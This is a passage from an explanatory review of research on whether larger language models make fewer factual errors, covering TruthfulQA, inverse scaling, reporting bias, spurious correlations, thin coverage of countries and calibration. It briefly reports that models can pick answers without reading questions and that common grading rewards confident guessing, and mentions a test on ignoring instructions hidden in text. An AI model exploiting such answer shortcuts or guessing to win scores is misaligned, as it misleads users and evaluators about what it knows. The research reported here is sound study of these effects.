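Newer scores are harder to interpret, partly because models may have been trained on the test questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of such contamination. *Inference-Time Intervention* notes that OpenAI did not check for it when reporting GPT-4's result. The same paper found no sign of it for LLaMA, so the rise across LLaMA's sizes is better evidence than a recent chat model's high score. *HalluLens* (2025) also reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

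A model can also often pick the right answer in the multiple-choice versions without seeing the question. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could do so 79.6% of the time. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, still identify the true one 68.9% of the time. 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, according to the study's web page, also called *Judging by the Cover*. Namjoo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a small language model trained to choose without seeing the question was right 83% of the time.

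A shortcut in the test doesn't prove that models use it. Nearly all the models in the 2025 follow-up did better on the two-choice version than on the old one, which would be surprising if they had been relying on the old version's clues. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that "no" is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception.

Public rankings are little help in judging the strongest models. In May 2026, the top entry on one TruthfulQA leaderboard was Granite 3.3 8B, which scored 66.9% and has only 8 billion parameters. Popular wrong answers can still mislead small models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every model family, but a model with half a billion parameters scored 22.4%, below the roughly 26% it would get by guessing.

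### When a decline turns back up

TruthfulQA was an early example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected more examples and gave awards to eleven tasks. For *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran those tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four.

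Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. On questions containing a negation, for instance, the distractor is to answer as if the "not" were missing. PaLM's accuracy on these questions was 46.3% at 8 billion parameters, 29.0% at 62 billion and 40.0% at 540 billion. The largest model reached 89.0% when the prompt included one worked example with the reasoning written out, so the 40.0% score did not reflect a lack of ability.

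The explanation is a hypothesis that Wei and colleagues did not test, and most of the eleven tasks concern reasoning or unusual instructions rather than facts. Trends can also reverse for the worse, as on a task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, where models first improved with size and then got worse.

It is less obvious why a larger base model should stop repeating popular misconceptions. If most text about broken mirrors mentions bad luck, a better fit to the corpus should make that answer more likely. For this trend to reverse, the model must be able to predict when a literal answer will follow.

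### Guessing what kind of author is writing

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models infer what kind of author produced the text so far. Reliable authors write about different subjects, but their work may share features such as a formal style. A model that groups these authors can predict that the next statement will be accurate even on a new topic. This extends the earlier point about separating sources, since the model learns a general type of author as well as particular ones.

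Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity after it had read a TruthfulQA question but before it answered. The classifier did better than chance at predicting whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. The question alone had therefore already affected how likely the model was to answer truthfully.

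Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% as rated by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by people. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the automated score to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement. Because learning a fact about blood types can't help a model answer a question about the climate, the researchers argue that fine-tuning had shifted the model toward answering as a truthful type of author would.

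Alternatively, the model may have learned to say "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues mention this possibility, and the pattern of negations found by Namjoo and colleagues makes it more plausible. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers clearly lowered the score, to 30.7%.

Joshi and colleagues found cleaner evidence by training small models on invented arithmetic. The equations came from several named authors, who used either the true or the false meaning of each symbol. When some authors were reliable about every symbol and others about none, a classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer truthfully, even for symbols the classifier had not seen. When each author was reliable about a different set of symbols, the classifier predicted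 less accurately. A general notion of truthfulness seems to depend on the training data containing authors who are reliable across many subjects.

Krestnikov's corpora had no such clue, because true and false solutions looked alike. That may be why consistent errors survived there while larger LLaMA models did better on popular misconceptions. If the author-type explanation is right, a larger model retains a misconception but learns which kinds of author tend to repeat it. The prompt and post-training then influence which kind it imitates, so relatively little post-training could change its answers a lot.

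### Which errors scale removes unaided

Scale best corrects scattered mistakes about facts that most writers get right. Suppose 95 of 100 documents give the correct date of a battle and the other five each give a different wrong one. A model that matches the corpus assigns a probability of 95% to the correct date and 1% to each wrong one. It needs only enough text to learn the frequencies and enough parameters to store them, not a preference for truth. Krestnikov's nine-point advantage adds modestly to this and would matter most where the right answer has no clear majority.

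More text of the same kind does not correct a widespread misconception, because it adds true and false versions in the same proportion. More parameters can help if the people who repeat the misconception write differently from those who know better. But the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, without post-training, still answered more than half of the TruthfulQA questions falsely. Much of the later progress came from developers choosing to train for accurate answers, which is a decision about what the model should do rather than a result of its size.

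The hardest case is an error that reliable sources share, such as a wrong figure that one textbook copies from another. A model couldn't detect the error from its frequency or the style of the sources, and a larger model would learn it more thoroughly.

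## Facts that go unsaid and correlations that mislead

A corpus can mislead a model even when every sentence in it is true. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so a common fact may appear in text less often than a rare one. Two things can also appear together so often that a model treats one as a sign of the other, and then makes mistakes when only one is present. A larger model can correct these errors only by making better use of the evidence it has.

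### Why "green banana" is the more common phrase

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana". Readers assume that bananas are yellow, so writers mention the colour mostly when a banana isn't yellow. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this gap between text and reality reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they counted 2.8 million uses of "murdered" but only 725,000 of "breathed". "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

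Gordon and Van Durme partly attribute the gap to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People also write about what matters to them. A report on a forest fire will give the number of people killed, but probably not the number of chipmunks.

People often imply facts they leave unsaid. Someone who complains that both legs hurt assumes that people have two. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do, and mentioning a blue pencil suggests that pencils are usually some other colour. A program that only counts phrases would miss these implications, but one that picked them up could recover much of what writers leave out.

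### Typical colours in larger language models

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested whether language models do more than count phrases. They used 521 objects whose typical colour people had chosen from 11 basic colours. Each model completed sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The baseline was the colour word that most often came before each object's name in Google's books, and it matched people's first choice for 36.3% of the objects. Earlier studies had found that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as that baseline. One of those models, RoBERTa, ranked green first for bananas.

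Larger models did much better. With five examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Google's PaLM rose from 43.8% at 8 billion parameters to 58.2% at 62 billion and 64.9% at 540 billion. On objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the phrase counts. Of the ten errors that Liu and colleagues sampled from this group, nine were debatable, such as calling mangoes yellow when the reference answer was orange, and one was a clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red.

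The largest models also followed the phrase counts from books slightly less closely. Between the smallest and largest PaLM, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The largest model's answers were therefore closer to people's judgments than to the counts, the reverse of the smallest model's.

This is consistent with pretraining rewarding a better fit to the corpus. Predicting the word before "banana" differs from predicting what follows "most bananas are", and a good model can learn both. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned what words like "most" imply. When they replaced "most" with "few" in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy without examples fell from 55.5% to 22.5%, which at least shows that the model wasn't just returning the colour that usually goes with the object.

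Liu and colleagues could not inspect the models' training text, so Google's books are only a stand-in for it. Their counts cover phrases of two or three words, so they would miss longer passages that state the colour outright, which the larger models may have memorised. Results also varied with the prompt, and the largest PaLM scored only 42.6% without examples. The largest GPT-3 model had newer training data than the smaller ones, so PaLM gives a cleaner comparison of sizes. Liu and colleagues warn against generalising from colour to visual reasoning in general. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the test on newer models.

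### What people leave out of captions

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found much less improvement in models that learn from captioned images. They also started from Grice's principle. Someone who posts a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat to the left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. For similar reasons, people rarely write how many objects a picture shows, what is absent from it, or what happened before or after.

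Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B captions for words such as "left of", "not" and "before". They read samples of the matches to discard cases like "jeans under $25", where "under" doesn't describe a position. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe spatial relations, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe time and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

They tested OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on LAION. In the spatial test, the model chooses "on", "under", "left of" or "right of" to describe how two household objects are placed. In the negation test, it chooses among four captions saying that an object is *not* something, only one of which is true. The other two tests involve counting objects and telling whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. People score 100% on all four. The table compares the smallest and largest OpenCLIP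 designs with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that writes answers in text and was trained on different data.

| Test | Guessing | Smallest OpenCLIP | Largest OpenCLIP | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 25.0% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 98.3% |
| Negation | 25.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 56.1% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 43.4% | 59.0% | 85.8% |
| Before or after | 50.0% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 84.0% |

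OpenCLIP scores below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, it picks "a car that is not red" because the caption mentions both "car" and "red".

Kamath and colleagues then fitted scaling curves to 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in number of parameters, dataset (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion images) and number of training examples seen. As compute increased, the error rate dropped steeply on ImageNet, fell very slightly on negation, to about 87%, and didn't fall at all on spatial relations and time. Counting improved, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute. The images in the counting test came from OpenCLIP's own training data.

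Kamath and colleagues go too far in saying this proves that scale alone can't solve the problem, since they acknowledge that scaling curves can fail at much larger sizes. The result may also depend on how CLIP models learn. In training, a CLIP model matches each caption to its picture from among the others in the batch. Recognising the objects is usually enough for that, so the model can ignore "left of" even when a caption includes it.

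Still, Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% on spatial relations with only 7 billion parameters, which suggests that the data and training method matter more here than size. Its developers have not published all of its training data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better captions.

Kamath and colleagues showed that people will supply the missing information if asked. They had people caption 100 photographs using the instructions from a standard dataset, and only two captions contained a negation and two described time. When the instructions asked for these things, 52 captions contained a negation and 44 described time. When the instructions only required at least 50 words, people gave more positions and counts but still no negation or time.

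Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning it on the same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 50.7%. The gain from the counting data was modest, but the experiment was tiny compared with pretraining.

### Why scale helped with colours

A model can work out that bananas are yellow from text that never says "yellow banana", such as advice to wait until the peel turns yellow. A larger model is better at combining such clues. Colours also transfer easily between objects in pictures. As Kamath and colleagues point out, black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model that has seen plenty of black things can recognise the colour on something new. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) checked LAION captions for reporting bias about colour and concluded that a lack of this bias can't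 explain why models trained on images do well on questions about colour.

"Before" is harder to learn, because a stadium before a game looks nothing like a classroom before an exam. The model needs examples from many different situations, but very few captions provide them. More parameters don't help much with so few examples, and more captions of the same kind add examples only slowly.

Liu and colleagues studied language models, whose training text contains "not" and "before" all the time, while Kamath and colleagues studied models that match images to captions. This difference in training may explain part of the difference in their results, but neither study tested this directly.

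### Backgrounds that give the wrong answer

Pickup trucks appear in the countryside more often than in city centres, so a model may learn to treat fields in the background as evidence that a vehicle is a pickup. It will then do badly on pickups in cities. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos studied this problem in 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026).

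Their hardest test, UrbanCars, uses artificial pictures with a car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to say whether the car is a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. The combinations of car, background and object make eight groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on its worst group. In a second test, CelebA, the model has to say whether a person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair. Gender is the misleading clue, and models usually do worst on blond men.

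Sarridis and colleagues calculated how closely scores tracked parameter count and training dataset size. Because models differ in many ways at once, the researchers also identified 11 groups of models that differed in size but had the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (how finely the model divides a picture). The last column gives the average change from a smaller model to a larger one within those groups.

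| Test | Rank correlation with parameters | Rank correlation with dataset size | Change with a larger matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 matched comparisons. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13. The 4.2-point decline comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In their nine comparisons, the larger model did about 15 points worse on average, while in the other 17 it did about 1.5 points better. A larger model is therefore not a reliable remedy, but these results don't show that larger models are generally more easily misled.

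Parameters helped most when the background and the object both fitted the car (a correlation of 0.52) and much less when both pointed to the wrong answer (0.16), which is a clue to the cause. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is informative. Dataset size had about the same correlation in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). Hall and colleagues found a similar contrast between data and parameters in their small image classifiers.

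More data also helped only up to a point. Models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of web images, averaged 21.2% on UrbanCars with 13 million images, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with about a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Part of the overall correlation with dataset size may therefore come from the smallest datasets, whose models could barely recognise anything. A larger collection can also bring in worse material, as in the LAION datasets that Birhane and colleagues compared.

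The evidence on curation is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues stress that models trained on a curated dataset, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an uncurated dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation, but the two averages cover different models. At about a billion images, training on a filtered dataset and on its unfiltered counterpart gave the same UrbanCars score, 62.0%, but on CelebA the filtered dataset gave 81.1% and the unfiltered one 52.7%. Filtering can evidently help a lot, but which errors it reduces may depend on what it removes.

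### Countries and topics with little coverage

Some facts are missing from a model because few people write about the place or subject. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49–50% on the United Kingdom and the United States. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 28–29% on Nigeria and 66–79% on the other two countries.

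Afolabi and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help, but they didn't compare different sizes of the same model. The strongest models also got about twice as many Nigerian questions right as two 8-billion-parameter models adapted to Nigerian languages, which scored 15% and 11%. But the strongest models still had a gap between countries of at least 37 points, larger than the 30-point average for all eight models.

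A direct comparison of model sizes comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the score followed an S-shaped curve in

1.48 × log₁₀(parameters) + 0.46 × log₁₀(publications on the topic)

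By this formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many publications. Scale can therefore make up for thin coverage, but the model may have to be very large. The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

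Those two topics make the problem look worse than it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across all 24 topics, its scores barely correlated with the number of publications (0.02), which Smith and colleagues attribute to the model doing well on nearly every topic. The formula also explains only about 60% of the variation between scores, and the study covers only references in English.

Coverage depends on the kind of fact as well as the country. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries, and it answered 98% of the politics questions and 96% of the culture questions correctly, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The culture questions concerned well-known things such as landmarks, and everyday life may be harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture, but only 12%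 of those about Ethiopian culture. On ordinary trivia, a model can even do better on Africa than on Europe. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that Llama 3 answered 57% of questions about Africa correctly and 48% of those about Europe at 8 billion parameters, and 72% and 66% at 70 billion. This may be because quiz questions about Africa stick to better-known facts.

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models miss the statistics because the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mostly of prose. The figures may instead be too new, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single 2024 survey. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, but there were only three such questions.

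Language affected scores less than country did. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average score by 9 points, and letting the models reply in English barely changed the results, so translation didn't cause most of the errors. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that larger models narrowed the gap between languages with more and less training text in mathematics, but a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas it has to get Nigeria's fertility rate from a source.

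## Calibration and what it is measured against

A model that gets Nigeria's fertility rate wrong could still be useful if it assigned its answer a low probability. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. This matters for the factual half of the claim under test because a larger model might keep some of its errors but get better at assigning them low probabilities. Whether a model appears calibrated depends on what researchers check its probabilities against.

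### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

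The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is (50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 10 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE and still get many answers wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The ECE also changes with the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It needs no bins, but a model can improve its score through more accurate answers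 as well as better calibration.

### Why pretraining rewards calibration

In the optician example, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the frequencies in the corpus, so pretraining rewards calibration against the corpus. Overconfidence can produce a higher loss than treating both answers as equally likely. If the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.88 bits for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70%, 1.00 at 50% and 1.10 at 90%.

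*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the set of all statements to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model gives this set more total probability than the corpus does, multiplying each probability in the set by the same factor, slightly below one, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the loss. Training that has reached a minimum should therefore have closed the gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

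A model can phrase one answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so users care about the total probability of all the phrasings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved that a model is calibrated about such groups of phrasings exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence in them would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments whenever the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This prediction should be easy when the question asks for a capital city and hard when it requires a long calculation.

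### Does calibration improve with size?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. On a large collection of multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with the number of parameters in almost all cases. Calibration was best when the options had letters and the prompt included worked examples. It became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

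*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two generations of OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-3.5 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 55% of the time. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time at the same probability. The paper suggests that scale may be the reason, but the two models differed in more than size.

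Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. In more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, they sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, even those with under a billion parameters. The small models got more questions wrong, but their answers also varied more, which lowered their measured confidence. Kadavath and colleagues instead measured confidence as the probability of a single letter, so both results can hold.

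Users of commercial chatbots mostly see the confidence a model states in words or numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Within each generation, the larger model had the better (lower) Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. Since the Brier score also rewards right answers, some of the larger models' advantage probably comes from knowing more.

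### What post-training and reasoning change

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training on a set of exam-style questions. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in a preference-trained version of their models. They largely fixed it on three tests by flattening the probabilities by the same amount each time, which suggests that preference training had mainly made them too extreme.

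Calibration appears to depend on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which added preference training to the fine-tuning, was badly overconfident. Preference training rewards a model for producing the favoured answer, whether or not its probabilities match any frequency.

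But post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the base versions at every size tested. Developers can also correct some of the miscalibration that post-training causes. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model, Gemma 3 12B, to adjust GPT-4o's confidence and cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

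Training a model to reason before answering seems to improve calibration on some tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. Llama 3.1 guessed better at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but its ECE was higher (0.185 compared with 0.142) because its confidence rose by more than its accuracy.

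Results are less consistent when one model is compared with itself. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving a problem, and on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. The most common answer among 50 samples was nearly always right, but many of the samples gave a different answer.

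Recent leading models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find. On a test of mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3 was the second-best performer but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.13 with an accuracy of only 41%. Size alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

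### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Good calibration can lead a model to produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well must give some probability to sentences like this, because people write them. But when it generates one, the details will almost certainly be false, and there is no general rule the model could use to determine which details are true.

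Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next such statement will be about someone new as 200/1,000, or 20%. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays of people not in the corpus. Nothing in the corpus distinguishes the right date from the other 364, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

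Kalai and Vempala proved a general version of this, which in rough form is

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when the corpus is large and false statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. The proof also assumes that the unseen facts are similarly probable. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, the guarantee becomes empty once the corpus is large enough.

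The result holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true. More data may not help much, because extra text repeats some of the rare facts but also adds new ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen only once stays about the same as the collection grows. A model with more parameters still can't learn a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain.

The argument does not apply to facts that follow rules, such as sums, or to facts that appear many times. The titles of most published papers appear many times because indexes and CVs repeat them, so the false references that Smith and colleagues studied must have some other cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, which would fit the finding that references improved as models gained parameters.

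A model can avoid inventing facts by giving up calibration in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it would predict text very badly.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the other gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Developers who pick the version with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

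Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. At the 50% threshold, the model that is 30% sure would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing (0.3 − 0.7).

Kalai and colleagues base this argument on incentives and did not train models under different grading rules to see whether the models guessed less. If they are right, some confident errors persist because of how people score models, and a larger model scored the same way would still be rewarded for guessing.

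### Matching the corpus but not the world

The model that writes "she" for an optician 75% of the time has no calibration error when measured against the text, but it is off by 15 percentage points when measured against real opticians. Reporting only the first result would make the model look unbiased.

Shared misconceptions raise the same problem. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to hold only for questions that resemble the training text, and they name TruthfulQA as a likely exception. Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers, so a misconception in the corpus doesn't always spoil calibration. But they warn that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". If a test's answers come from the same textbooks as the corpus, a mistake in those textbooks will look like well-calibrated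 knowledge.

For a better check, Michael and colleagues compared the models' confidence with an independent record, the official US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. When a guess had to be within one year of the true age at death, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were too confident about the hard questions and not confident enough about the easy ones, as people often are. These errors are more striking because the tables may have been in the training data.

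### Calibrated overall but not for a group

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average but not on every topic. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about two countries with 70% confidence in each answer. It could be right 70% of the time overall, but more often than that about one country and less often about the other.

| Questions about | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
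|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 800 | 600 | 75% | −5 points |
| Nigeria | 200 | 100 | 50% | +20 points |
| Both | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0 points |

The overall ECE is zero, but a user who asks only about Nigeria gets wrong answers half the time at a stated confidence of 70%. Testing the model on a million more questions in the same proportions would still give an ECE of zero.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration. It starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. Within each group, among the cases to which the model assigns probability v, the share that turn out true must be close to v. In the example, the model would have to lower its confidence to 50% for Nigeria and raise it to 75% for the United Kingdom, and both changes would make its confidence more informative. The paper proves that a multicalibrated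 predictor exists for any list of large groups and need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

The groups have to be large because a few dozen cases give little evidence of how often a prediction comes true. Multicalibration protects only the groups on the list. It also doesn't equalize error rates across groups, a separate goal that can conflict with it.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) looked for such gaps between racial groups. The researchers gave models descriptions of people from US census data and asked for the probability that each earned more than $50,000 a year. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people consistently lower scores than Asian or white people whose actual chance of a high income was the same. Because the comparison already accounts for real income differences between the groups, the gap is a factual error, and it occurred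 in models with tens of billions of parameters. These two models showed the most striking gaps, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

Calibration can also vary with the user's language. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. An average over mostly English questions would have hidden Llama 3's poorer calibration in other languages.

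Developers can correct group errors after training if they have enough labelled examples. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) did this for language models that judge which of two responses is better, improving them by measuring and adjusting their scores without changing the size of the model. Its method searched for types of comparison where the judge's confidence was off, and the resulting multicalibration did at least as well as ordinary calibration on every dataset tested.

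### Questions with no outcome to check

The calibration evidence supports the factual half of the claim only in a narrow sense. Larger models often give users a better idea of which answers to doubt, but this does not show that scale removes errors. Pretraining pushes even small models toward the frequencies in their corpus, and checking whether those frequencies are right about the world, or about a particular group, requires outside records.

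The evidence can't test the other half of the claim, that the remaining biases are a matter of values, because calibration can only be measured against an outcome. Counting nurses can show whether a model is right that 87% of them are women, but not whether a school worksheet should call the nurse "she". Researchers could survey the public, and a model that predicted 60% approval when 60% approved would be calibrated about public opinion, but that wouldn't show that the majority is right.

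Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, someone has to decide how confident it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it is likely to do, which varies with the use and the user. A threshold of 50% may suit a pub quiz, while a doctor checking a dose might want 99%, though the model's probabilities can be the same in both cases.

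## Stereotype tests across model sizes

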